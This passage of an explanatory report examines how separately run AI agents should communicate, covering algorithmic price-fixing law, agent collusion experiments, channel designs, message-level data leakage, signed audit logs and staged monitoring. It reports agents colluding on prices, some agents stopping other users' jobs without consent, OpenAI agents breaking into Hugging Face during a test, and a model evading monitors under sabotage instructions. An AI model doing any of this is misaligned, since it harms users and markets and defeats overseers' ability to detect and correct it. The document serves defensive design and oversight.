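In 2025, another appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels didn't break the law by licensing software from the same supplier, as Skadden's *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants* reports. (Skadden represents Caesars in the Atlantic City case.) Data pooling seems to explain much of the difference between the rulings. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, points out that the lower court in the Atlantic City case thought the guests had not alleged any pooling, while the Third Circuit thought they had. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* that the case could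 reach the Supreme Court.

Recent settlements also focus on data. RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, settled with the Department of Justice in November 2025 without admitting liability. Cooley's *Navigating Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Software* (2026) explains that RealPage must stop using rival landlords' private data to recommend rents in real time. The company must also remove or change features such as automatic acceptance, which steer landlords towards the same prices. LexBlog's *2025 antitrust round up* (2026) adds that the restrictions cover sensitive data less than a year old.

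Some states have gone further. California's new law makes it easier to bring a case, because plaintiffs no longer have to rule out that the companies acted in parallel but independently, according to Capstone's *The Growing Antitrust Risk for Pricing Software Firms*. New York prohibits rent-setting software that draws on data from several unrelated landlords. Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* notes that the ban applies even if the data is public. By January 2026, RealPage had asked a court to block the New York law, as Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) reports.

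Law360's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices* describes another case, a proposed class action that accuses California fuel retailers of handing confidential data and pricing decisions to a software company, Kalibrate. Airline passengers have made similar claims about a data hub that several major US airlines share, according to Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange*.

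### What EU law covers

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements between firms and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement. Competitors can therefore break EU law by exchanging sensitive information, such as the prices they plan to charge, even if they promise each other nothing.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this to shared software in its 2016 *Eturas* ruling. The administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system had sent travel agencies a message about a limit on online discounts. The court held that judges could presume an agency had colluded if it knew about the message and didn't distance itself from it. This test would be awkward to apply to AI agents, because an agent might read a rival's message and act on it before anyone at the firm knew it existed.

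Like US law, EU law has difficulty with firms that only watch each other's prices. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own initiative doesn't break competition law in most countries. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested that if evidence of harm grew, firms might have to prove that their algorithms hadn't contributed to an infringement, and Article 101 might extend to the companies that supply the technical expertise.

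### What a ban on channels would change

A ban would have little effect on tacit collusion, the form that competition law handles worst. The German stations could follow each other's prices without a channel, and prices were the only way Fish and colleagues' agents could influence each other. A ban would make open agreement harder, and there are good reasons to want that.

Firms that can't talk have to find a high price by trial and error. If one box maker raises its price to $1.50 while the other stays at $1.10, it loses all its orders until the other follows. With a channel, their agents could settle on $1.50 in seconds. One agent could also explain that a temporary price cut was only meant to clear old stock, which might prevent a price war. Talking does help people collude. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) cites a 2012 experiment by Fonseca and Normann in which people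 who could communicate kept colluding even where theory predicted they would stop.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) simulated a market with five buyers and five sellers, in which the sellers could chat. The sellers colluded sooner and more strongly when the researchers pressed them to make more profit, and mixing models from different companies didn't always reduce collusion. *Sticky Collusion*, which reused this market, identifies a weakness in it: each seller had only one lot to sell per hour, so undercutting gained it nothing. Real sellers would be more tempted to break an agreement.

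But a channel also leaves evidence, such as messages proposing a price, that plaintiffs in price-fixing cases usually lack. Technical records can also clear a firm. In October 2025, a US court ruled in favour of Yardi, another maker of rental software, after evidence about its source code failed to show that it used one customer's confidential data to advise another, LexBlog reports. Messages between agents can serve as evidence only if firms keep them and somebody can inspect them, which A2A doesn't guarantee. Hidden signalling would be harder to detect, even with complete logs.

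Banning rival sellers' agents from discussing future prices, production or customers would make more sense than closing every channel. These agents have few good reasons to discuss those subjects, so the ban would block very little useful communication. The retailer and the box maker are not competitors, so blocking their agents would lose the benefits of trade without stopping the two box makers from colluding. The ban would also need to cover intermediaries. A retailer's agent that mentions a rival's lower quote is bargaining, but a service that collects both box makers' planned prices and recommends a price to each is much closer to what the Atlantic City guests describe.

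Tacit collusion needs a different remedy. Clark and Ershov propose that regulators test pricing software in simulated markets and flag programs that punish competitors for cutting prices. Given Fish and colleagues' results, regulators would have to test each firm's instructions as well as its model. Regulators could also make it harder for firms to track competitors' prices, but customers use those prices to find the cheapest seller.

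### When agents have to share something

Agents can also coordinate without harming anyone outside the group, for example to conserve a shared resource. GovSim, an early test of this by Piatti and others (2024), simulated agents that drew on a resource such as a fishery and had to avoid exhausting it. Even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs, and communication was critical to the groups that succeeded.

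*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied more practical cases with newer models. In each of its 77 scenarios, several users needed the same thing, such as computing time or clinic appointments. In some runs, one agent served all the users. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other in only some of these runs.

In one group of scenarios, between four and 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight on a shared budget that couldn't cover them all. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result:

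| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents with a channel | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents without a channel | 7% | 2% |

The channel helped a great deal, but separate agents still achieved less than half of what a single agent did. In larger groups, many agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. Agents built on some other companies' models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent several times per run. This usually accompanied a higher total score, though the users whose jobs were stopped would probably have objected.

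More communication didn't always help. In the clinic, each urgent patient needed an appointment already booked for someone else, and success meant booking the urgent patient in time and finding the other patient a new slot. Opus 5's agents succeeded 81.0% of the time without direct messages and 69.5% with them. Only one of the five models did better with messages. The agents could still read a shared calendar and patient notes, which may have given them most of the information they needed.

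These experiments are closer to separate governance than most because each agent served a different user, but one research team still ran them all. Some of the solutions also depend on a common authority. Paliskara and colleagues got much better results on the shared budget by adding a lead agent to direct the others. Separate firms might not accept a lead agent, and for competing sellers it could be illegal, since a single agent that set both box makers' prices would be coordinating a cartel.

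Another solution, which needs less authority, is for whoever operates a shared booking system to block checkout until the agent has read its messages. The operator could do this without controlling any of the agents. When agents arranged group orders and bookings, they had nearly always sent the relevant request in time, but the agent placing the order had often not read it. When the researchers repeated failed Opus 5 runs with this check added, 73.1% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they repeated the runs unchanged.

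## Should the systems talk directly or through an intermediary?

The booking system that blocked checkout until an agent had read its messages was a simple intermediary. It prevented many failed bookings without checking what the messages said. Other intermediaries do much more, and in the strictest arrangement a person reads and retypes every message. More control usually slows communication, though, and some intermediaries learn things that neither firm wants them to know. For routine trade, the best compromise is probably fixed-format messages that pass through each firm's own gateway. A direct channel makes most sense for a few short, urgent messages, and the best precedent comes from aviation.

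### Six ways to connect two agents

Suppose the retailer's agent has to order ten thousand boxes. The least restrictive arrangement is free text over a direct channel, where whatever the agent writes goes straight into the context of the box maker's model. The agents wait only for each other's replies, and no intermediary learns what they say. But neither firm can stop a message in transit, so a hidden instruction or a leaked secret arrives before anyone can react.

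The firms can keep free text and each add a gateway, so that every message passes through the sender's outgoing checks and the receiver's incoming checks. Either firm can then hold or refuse a message. Checks by ordinary software add a fraction of a second, while a check by another language model may take several seconds. The full text passes through each gateway, which belongs to a firm entitled to read it. A firm can install its own gateway without asking anyone. However, secrets and instructions can be phrased in endless ways, so any filter will miss some.

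With fixed-format messages, agents fill in forms that the receiving software can check and reject in milliseconds. Agents can exchange these forms directly or through a gateway. Two firms using A2A, for example, could agree to accept only the structured part of each message. Forms fail when they have no field for something important, or when a value fits the format but is wrong.

A shared hub is a third-party service, such as a marketplace, that receives and forwards every message. Its operator can apply one set of rules to everyone, cut a dishonest seller off from all buyers at once, and hold offers until a deadline. However, the operator may learn every member's prices and customers.

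A one-way link lets information travel in only one direction. The box maker could send its stock levels to the retailer's agent, but the agent couldn't use the link to reply with a question or an order.

The slowest design uses a person as a relay. Someone at the retailer reads what the agent has written and passes it to the box maker if it seems sensible. People can stop any message and may notice that a request is absurd. But they also get tired, and Reid and colleagues say that one failure to plan for is oversight becoming overloaded before anyone can intervene.

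| Design | Who can stop a message | Added delay | What an intermediary learns | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, direct | Nobody in transit | None | Nothing | An injected instruction or a leak |
| Free text through gateways | Either firm | A fraction of a second to several seconds | Each firm's gateway sees the full text | The filter misses an unusual phrasing |
| Fixed-format messages | The receiving software, and any gateway | Milliseconds | Nothing, or the fields if there is a gateway | A valid value that is wrong or harmful |
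| Shared hub | The operator | Usually small, unless the operator holds messages | Who trades with whom, and often the content | An outage or break-in affects every member |
| One-way link | The sender, and any filter on the link | Small, but no reply can return | Nothing, unless the link has a filter | The sender can't tell whether the message arrived |
| Human relay | The person | Minutes to days | Everything the person reads | The person is tired, absent or misled |

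Firms can combine these designs. For example, a hub might accept only forms, and a person might relay only orders above a certain value.

### How much a message can carry

If the order form has five fields, each with four permitted values, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1,024, ways to fill it in. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no choice, and ten such choices distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so each form carries at most 10 bits.

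Suppose the agent can instead send 500 tokens of free text, where a token is a word or part of a word from a vocabulary of 50,000. One token carries at most log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, so the message carries up to about 7,800 bits. Real messages carry much less, since most sequences of tokens are gibberish, but the upper limit is still 780 times the form's.

Leaking data is much harder through the form than through free text. A 16-digit account number contains about 53 bits. An agent that an attacker has manipulated could hide the number in one free-text message, which in principle has room for more than a hundred such numbers. With the form, the agent would need at least six messages, each of which would also be a request for boxes. A gateway could reasonably flag six strange requests in a row.

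Besides keeping out injected text, the form makes testing easier. At one form per second, the box maker could try all 1,024 on its agent in about 17 minutes, although it would have to repeat the test because an agent may respond differently the next time. Nobody could test every possible free-text message. Forms are therefore much easier for a gateway to check than prose, so the format matters as much as the mediation.

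The 10-bit limit applies to each message, though, and agents can send many. One form per second adds up to 36,000 bits in an hour, more than four long free-text messages could carry. An agent could also convey information through the timing of its forms. Firms that want to limit leaks therefore need to cap the number of messages too. They should also be wary of adding a comment box, because a comment of only 50 tokens can carry up to 780 bits, 78 times as much as the rest of the form.

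The number of bits in a message is a poor measure of the damage it can do. If one permitted value is "cancel all orders", an agent can ruin the retailer's Christmas promotion with a valid form. In a power plant, the choice between opening and closing a valve takes one bit. So firms have to look at what the receiving system will do with each permitted value, and limit those actions. The box maker could require a person to confirm any cancellation within a week of delivery, however the request arrived.

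### Converting free text into a form

A firm may want the safety of forms even though its partners' agents write ordinary sentences. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) describes a gateway that converts such sentences into forms. A language model first turns the outside agent's message into structured fields. Ordinary software then checks that every value belongs to a closed vocabulary and has the right type. Some items, such as names, have to be free text, and the software replaces these with arbitrary labels. The firm's agent can then refer to each item by its label without reading the outside agent's words.

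A separate filter controls what goes out. When the agent looks something up in its user's data, the filter passes the answer on, removes it or makes it less specific. For example, it might replace "therapy appointment at three" with "busy at three". This filter has no contact with the outside agent, so an attacker can't argue with it.

The language model that converts messages still reads the hostile text, which could manipulate it into choosing the wrong value. The checking software limits the damage by accepting only values that the form allows. Another weakness is that the gateway learns its vocabulary from examples of harmless conversations. If those examples contain no damaged deliveries, the gateway may have no way to express an honest complaint about crushed boxes.

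### How aircraft coordinate directly

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a direct channel between aircraft whose operators are often in different countries. Large passenger aircraft have to carry it. Each unit sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, about once a second when they are close, and calculates their positions from the replies without help from controllers on the ground.

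If two aircraft may be on a collision course, each unit first alerts its pilots to the traffic. If the danger continues, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". The aircraft must not both go the same way, so the first unit to choose a direction sends the other a message restricting it to the opposite one. The essential content of this message is one bit, up or down. If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher address number switches. The pilots then fly the manoeuvre, and the system's calculations assume they start within five seconds.

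TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, lets two aircraft coordinate directly so that one climbs while the other descends. It works well partly because nobody gains from a collision, so neither side has a reason to lie. Every unit also follows the same published rules, and no unit can raise another subject. A retailer and a box maker have partly opposed interests and far more to discuss, so the success of TCAS is weak evidence that their agents should exchange free text. It is much better evidence for a direct channel limited to a few emergency messages. For example, if a wholesaler's ordering system started sending corrupted data to another company's system, it could also send a "disconnect now" message.

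TCAS is also a last resort. Air traffic controllers, who are the intermediary here, normally keep aircraft apart, and TCAS acts only when that has failed and there is no time to consult anyone.

### What went wrong at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane registered in Bahrain collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died. Both aircraft had TCAS, with no sign of a malfunction, and both were under the control of the same air traffic controller in Zurich. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders and radio recordings:

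| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---:|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts to instruct the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev, which has begun to descend, and "descend" to the Boeing |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" to the Boeing |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear it |
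| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first.

The crew's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. International rules left pilots free to use their own judgement. BFU concluded that these contradictions helped cause the accident. In October 2002, it recommended that pilots follow TCAS whatever a controller says, unless that would be too dangerous. Similarly, under US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that doesn't respond to an advisory "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation."

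In this case people had good reason to defer to the machine, because TCAS had fresher information. The controller couldn't have seen the Boeing's descent on his screen until 16 seconds after the advisory. But for a box order, the people involved usually have better information than the agents about what the firm wants, and waiting an hour does little harm, so a person's decision should normally prevail. Either rule is better than leaving everyone to guess, and the firms need to choose one before the agents and a manager disagree.

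The controller also didn't know about the disagreement. No automatic link sent TCAS advisories to the ground, and the Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report theirs. The BFU therefore recommended developing such a link. Similarly, if two firms' agents can make agreements directly, the people who can overrule them should find out about those agreements at once.

The accident also shows that a trained human intermediary can have too much to do and too few working tools. The controller was working alone while a colleague rested, and he was also guiding a third aircraft. Maintenance had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the danger and tried to phone him, but couldn't get through.

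Finally, TCAS's coordinated advice was safe only if both crews followed it. Once the Tupolev was descending, the Boeing got closer to it by following the advice to descend faster. TCAS could reverse its advice only under certain conditions, which this encounter didn't meet. After European observers found weaknesses in these rules, engineers proposed a change in 2004 for cases where one aircraft doesn't follow its advisory (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018). A later version of TCAS can recognise when two aircraft are descending or climbing together.

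Suppose a retailer's agent and a box maker's agent agree that the box maker will deliver the boxes, so the retailer's agent cancels the lorry it had booked. A manager at the box maker, who doesn't know about the agreement, tells the warehouse to wait for the retailer's lorry. The boxes don't get delivered, even though each side acted reasonably. The agents would need a way to report that one side has departed from the plan, and a rule for what to do next.

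### One-way links and guards

Armed forces and intelligence services have long had to move information between networks with different levels of secrecy. One of their tools is the data diode, a link that physically carries signals in only one direction. A common version uses an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software error can send data backwards.

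The diode's direction determines what it protects. If reports can only enter a secret network, its secrets can't leave through the diode, but harmful content can still come in. An AI agent inside might read a planted instruction and delete files or distort its summaries. Power plants usually want the opposite direction, so that measurements can go out to the company's office network but commands can't come in. An outside agent could use those measurements to predict when a pump will fail, but its advice would have to reach the plant's operators by another route.

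A data diode carries data in only one direction, so the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, and diode systems often send data more than once. A bigger problem is that most useful work needs a reply. A second diode in the opposite direction would allow replies, but it would also restore a two-way channel, and the safety of that channel would depend on whatever checks the messages.

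Classified networks often use an intermediary called a guard, a gateway that releases a message only if it satisfies rules about matters such as its format and secrecy label. Guards work best with fixed-format messages, such as position reports. Free text often needs a human reviewer, because software can search for forbidden words but has trouble recognising a reworded secret. Language models make this harder because they are very good at rephrasing.

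The comparison with separately governed agents is imperfect because a single government can own both networks and the guard between them, and can discipline anyone who bypasses the guard. The retailer and the box maker would each need a guard, and neither could inspect the other's.

### Adding a layer of trust

Some researchers would rather make the agents easier to trust than interfere with their messages. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes protocols that would work alongside A2A and MCP, in four layers: identity, discovery, permission negotiation and record-keeping.

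An agent's identity card would be more informative than an A2A Agent Card. It would establish who developed the agent, what code it runs, who operates it and in what setting. It would also set the agent's maximum permissions. A registry would check these details and sign the card, so an attacker who took over the box maker's account still couldn't pass off different software as the approved version. To advertise a skill or tool, an agent would have to show a credential signed by the supplier of that skill or tool. This would help with false claims about access, but it couldn't prove that the box maker will deliver by Friday.

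Before they start work, the two agents prove their identities by signing random numbers. The system then calculates what they may do in that session:

permitted actions = actions on both agents' lists ∩ actions the responding agent's policy allows

Suppose the retailer's agent may request quotes, place orders and open disputes, while the box maker's agent may handle quotes, orders and refunds. Both lists include quotes and orders, but if the box maker allows new customers only to request quotes, the session permits only quotes. A mistake in the box maker's policy could at worst let the retailer's agent place orders too, because the signed lists still apply. But the rule may be too strict for some work, since firms often turn to another firm's agent for something their own agent isn't allowed to do.

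InterSAGE offers both direct and mediated introductions. In direct mode, each side checks the other's card with the registry, which takes at least two queries. In mediated mode, a trusted service coordinates the exchange and stores the results of earlier checks, which saves time but adds a component that has to stay available and secure. In both modes, each agent's private key stays on its own side. The mediation covers only the introduction, so the agents could still communicate directly afterwards.

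The evidence for InterSAGE is thin so far. Zou and colleagues compare it on paper with more than 50 related efforts, and leave speed tests, formal proofs and simulated attacks to later work. They also consider how InterSAGE and three other designs would handle four failures, including a badly written policy and an operator's stolen credential. They judge that InterSAGE's protection holds in three cases and partly fails when the credential is stolen, while AgentMesh, a Microsoft project with a similar aim, fails in two cases and partly fails in the other two. Because Zou and colleagues chose the scenarios and judged the results themselves, the comparison is better for explaining how the designs differ than for predicting which would survive a real attack.

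They also assume that the registry is honest and that nobody can break into the component that holds an agent's key. They accept that a compromised registry would be catastrophic.

Even if everything worked, InterSAGE wouldn't stop an agent from misusing permissions it has. If someone manipulated the retailer's agent into ordering too many boxes, the order would still carry a valid signature. InterSAGE's delegation rules also don't allow an agent to create a subordinate in another organisation's account, so on their own they wouldn't give the print firm's agent proof that the retailer had started the job, which was one of the most serious gaps in A2A. InterSAGE would make it easier to decide whom to deal with and to establish afterwards who did what, but a firm would still need to limit what its agent can do.

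### The case against intermediaries

People who favour direct contact complain mainly that intermediaries are slow, can fail, gain power over their users and learn secrets.

The first complaint applies mostly to human intermediaries. The bargaining agents in Liang and Xu's experiments took about three rounds to agree, or six messages if each round needs an offer and a reply. A person who spent two working hours on each message would add 12 working hours, while a gateway that took two seconds would add 12 seconds. Very few business deals would be affected by a 12-second delay. Those that would, such as trades on a fast-moving market, usually suit fixed-format messages that software can check almost instantly. A firm can also let its agents negotiate freely and have a person approve only the final agreement, as Maersk does.

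A failure is more serious at a hub. If twenty firms trade with one another through a single hub, an outage cuts all 190 connections between them, whereas the failure of one firm's gateway cuts only that firm's 19. An attacker who takes over the hub could also try to alter everyone's orders. Firms can detect changes if they sign their messages, but the attacker could still delay or block those messages. A second hub would help, as long as it doesn't depend on the same software and suppliers.

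Firms also have to decide what happens to messages while an intermediary is down. Letting them through unchecked keeps trade going, but it gives attackers a reason to cause outages. For ordinary orders, stopping the messages and having employees phone each other is safer. Blocking an emergency signal like those in TCAS could be more dangerous than letting it through unchecked, which is a good reason to send such signals directly.

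A hub is safer than direct links in one respect, because its operator can disconnect everyone at once if a planted instruction starts to spread from agent to agent. With direct links, twenty firms would each have to notice the problem and act.

But a hub operator that can disconnect everyone can also exclude a competitor or favor its own products. The hub's members could run it as a cooperative, as banks do with Swift, though cooperatives can also shut out newcomers. Leaving a hub is hard even with common standards, because firms join mainly to reach the other firms on it. A box maker, for example, gains little by moving alone to an empty marketplace. These problems strengthen the case for keeping a direct channel as a fallback where one hub already dominates a market.

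The problem of secrets has no complete solution. An intermediary that reads messages can block harmful ones, but its operator also learns what the messages contain, a particular worry when rival sellers share a hub. If the two firms encrypted their messages, the operator could check only who was writing to whom, when and how much. Even this can be revealing. A sudden burst of messages from the retailer to five box makers, for example, suggests that the retailer is unhappy with its current supplier.

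The firms can reduce the problem by dividing the work between their own gateways and the hub. Each firm's gateway reads and checks the content, while the hub confirms identities and delivers encrypted messages that it can't read. No outsider then learns the prices, and the operator can still remove a dishonest member. However, each firm has to rely on the other firms' gateways, which it can't see, and a florist with two employees is unlikely to run a good one. Small firms may reasonably prefer to let a hub read their orders, much as they already let an email provider scan their messages for viruses.

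## How can the traffic be monitored, and what does monitoring miss?

A gateway or hub has to decide within seconds whether to let a message through, and it will sometimes be wrong. Monitoring gives firms another chance to catch a problem, during the exchange or afterwards, and it can work on a direct channel too. A firm can monitor its own agent fairly well, but monitoring the whole exchange is harder. Each firm sees only its own half, harmful messages are rare, and agents may eventually communicate in forms that people can't read.

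### What each party can see

Firms can monitor the content of messages, the pattern of contacts, the actions that follow and the behaviour of a whole market, but no single party is well placed to monitor all four.

| What to watch | Who can watch it | What it might reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of messages | Both firms, and any intermediary that can read them | A planted instruction or a leaked price | Harm that shows only in later actions |
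| Who contacts whom, and when | Each firm for its own contacts, and a hub's operator for all members | A sudden burst of messages to a new partner | A harmful message sent at a normal time |
| Actions that follow | The firm whose agent acts | A search of customer records just after an outside message | Anything the other firm's agent does |
| Patterns across a market | A marketplace, payment company or regulator with data from many firms | Thousands of agents changing supplier at once | Contact outside the systems it can see |

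Actions are often more informative than messages. In the "revised drawing" example, the message looked like ordinary business. The retailer could have noticed its own tool fetching an internal page, but the box maker's other customers could not have seen this.

Market-wide patterns are the hardest to see. Reid and colleagues point out that a firm can see everything its own agents do and still not know that they are part of a harmful pattern. They suggest combining data from many firms into measures that would reveal such patterns. They also want firms that share an environment to report incidents to each other, since otherwise each may have to discover the same failure itself.

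### A record that spans two firms

Suppose the retailer wanted 10,000 boxes and a convoy of lorries delivers 100,000. Both firms have logs, but these may use different names for the same order, and either firm could have edited its own. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. Their remedy has three parts, which firms need to agree on before anything goes wrong: shared identities, records that each side signs, and a log that neither can secretly alter. For the box order, it could work like this:

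1. Each firm registers its agent's public key under the company's name, in the contract or in a registry that both trust. Anyone who checks a signature can then tell which firm made it.
2. The retailer's gateway gives the order a unique number, and every later message about the order repeats it.
3. When the gateway sends the order, it signs a record of the time, the order number and the message's fingerprint. This is a short code calculated from the message, and changing a single character produces a completely different code.
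4. The box maker's gateway calculates the fingerprint of the message it received and signs its own record. Each firm also signs records of what its agent did next, such as booking time on a machine.
5. Both firms add their records to a shared log. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so anyone who changes an old entry must also change all the later ones. Both firms keep a copy, and a rewritten copy wouldn't match the other.

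Investigators join the two firms' records by collecting the original messages from both, checking them against the fingerprints and lining them up by order number. If both firms signed for the same message and the order in it is for 10,000 boxes, the mistake happened at the box maker. If the order is for 100,000, the mistake happened at the retailer, whose records should show whether a person or an agent added the zero. If the fingerprints differ, either something changed the message on the way or one firm's record is false. If the box maker has no entry at all, the message may have got lost, or the box maker may have left it out.

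The shared log doesn't need to contain any prices, because each firm can keep its messages and share only their fingerprints. But if a form is short enough to have only 1,024 possible contents, anyone with access to the log could calculate all 1,024 fingerprints and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each message before calculating its fingerprint prevents this.

Reid and colleagues note that a signed record commits a firm to a version of events but doesn't prove that the events happened. The box maker could sign a false record of what its factory did, or leave out an internal action that the retailer can't see.

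Existing protocols provide only some of this. Kang and Diponegoro found that A2A's official Traceability extension adds shared identifiers, like the order number in the second step, but not a tamper-evident log or a way to replay a decision. MCP returns structured results from tools but doesn't stop anyone from altering the record later. ERC-8004's records are hard to alter because they are stored on a blockchain, but the protocol doesn't define which events a firm should record. Firms that want a joint record have to design most of it themselves.

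### Tracing an instruction to its origin

A joint record shows which messages the firms exchanged, but investigators may also need to know why an agent acted. Suppose the box maker's agent sends an order to a strange address. Investigators would find which agent changed the address, then check what that agent had read and who had sent it. If the new address came from the retailer's agent, they would continue the search at the retailer and might trace the address to a web page its agent had read.

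Several things can break this trail. Agents reword what they pass on, so a search for the original wording may find nothing. The web page may have changed since the retailer's agent read it, so the retailer needs a stored copy of what the agent saw. A subcontractor such as the print firm may not take part in the shared log.

Even a complete log can leave doubt about why an agent acted as it did. If the agent read ten documents before changing an address, the log doesn't show which of them led to the change. Investigators could rerun the agent with a different document removed each time, repeating each test because the agent's behaviour varies. If the address nearly always changes when a certain document is present and almost never changes without it, that document is probably the cause.

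These tests require access to the same model, which may be impossible even when one company owns everything. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

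### Why most alarms can be false

Investigations begin only once somebody has noticed a problem. When harmful messages are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a hub carries a million messages a day, ten of them harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it would catch nine harmful messages (10 × 0.90) and flag about 10,000 harmless ones (999,990 × 0.01), so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

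If each alarm took three minutes to check, the hub would need about 63 people working eight hours a day. After a few hundred false alarms in a row, many would probably stop looking closely.

The operator could add a second monitor that examines only the messages the first one flagged. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, it would confirm about eight of the nine real alarms and only 100 of the false ones. But both monitors may well flag the same harmless messages, especially if they use similar models. If the second monitor confirmed 20% of the first one's false alarms, 2,000 would remain.

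The operator could also monitor fewer messages. Suppose that 20,000 of the million messages place an order, move money or release customer data, and that these include eight of the ten harmful ones:

| Arrangement | Harmful messages caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One monitor, all messages | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Two monitors, unrelated mistakes | 8.1 | 100 | 7% |
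| Two monitors, 20% of false alarms confirmed | 8.1 | 2,000 | 0.4% |
| One monitor, 20,000 important messages | 7.2 | 200 | 3% |
| Two monitors with unrelated mistakes, 20,000 important messages | 6.5 | 2 | 76% |

The last arrangement leaves the staff with about eight or nine alarms a day, most of them real, but it misses three or four harmful messages instead of one. That may be a good trade if the missed messages cause little damage, but a bad one if any of them could cut off a hospital's supplies.

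The results also depend on how common harm is. Riegler and Gautam classified 2.6% of posts on Moltbook as injection attempts. If the same share of a million messages were harmful, the original monitor would catch 23,400 of the 26,000 harmful messages and raise fewer than 10,000 false alarms, so most alarms would be real. A monitor that works well on an open forum may therefore be nearly useless on a channel between two regular partners where harmful messages are rare.

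### What one owner can monitor

OpenAI monitors its own models in stages for much the same reason. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the stages as activation probes, a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a response by people. The probes are small detectors that read a model's internal activity. They check every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to systems that use more compute, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Those systems examine the model's actions, any reasoning available to them and the full sequence of events.

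OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. The company requires it for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. For Astra, a stronger model, it monitors all use with tools. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) extended this to customers' use of Astra.

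Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's monitoring was narrower, concentrating on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, which Henry quotes, the newer system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, but it's plausible that the newer system would have helped if it had been running.

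OpenAI can attempt all this because it controls the model, the agents and the computers they run on. The retailer can inspect its own agent's actions, and perhaps its reasoning, but if it rents the model, it probably can't read the model's internal activity. All it can see of the box maker's agent is the messages that agent sends. The retailer also can't test the box maker's monitor or find out whether it is running.

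A partial exception would be if both firms rented Astra. OpenAI's monitoring would then cover both agents, and OpenAI might see more of the exchange than either firm. But its monitoring is meant to detect misbehaving agents and wouldn't necessarily detect a supplier breaking a contract. OpenAI also couldn't follow the exchange if the box maker switched to another company's model.

Full access doesn't guarantee detection. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when researchers told it to commit sabotage. Astra stayed within security limits better than Sol overall, so these tests mostly show what the model can do when told to misbehave. They still give a reason not to rely on an agent's own account, which is often the best evidence another firm could offer.

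### Automatic pauses

Even a correct alarm doesn't help if it's seen too late. When OpenAI's system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to send this alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up the activity. It expects the teams to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The whole process could take an hour, during which two agents exchanging a message every two seconds would send 1,800 messages.

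Firms could let software pause the exchange. For example, if a retailer normally orders 10,000 boxes a week, its gateway could slow its agent down at 20,000, hold orders for a person's approval at 30,000 and disconnect the agent at 50,000. The box maker could set its own limits on incoming orders. Either firm can do this alone because it only has to stop its own side of the exchange.

Reid and colleagues propose another check, in which each agent states the terms in a structured form before committing to a deal. Software could compare the two forms and pause the deal if a figure is 10,000 in one and 100,000 in the other. This would raise far fewer false alarms than a general search for suspicious messages, because it looks for a specific disagreement. It would miss a mistake that both agents had made.

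They also suggest a clearance period, during which either principal can still cancel. If detecting and checking a problem takes up to an hour, a two-hour clearance period would leave time to cancel every order placed in the meantime. But it would not undo the disclosure of a customer record that the other firm had already received.

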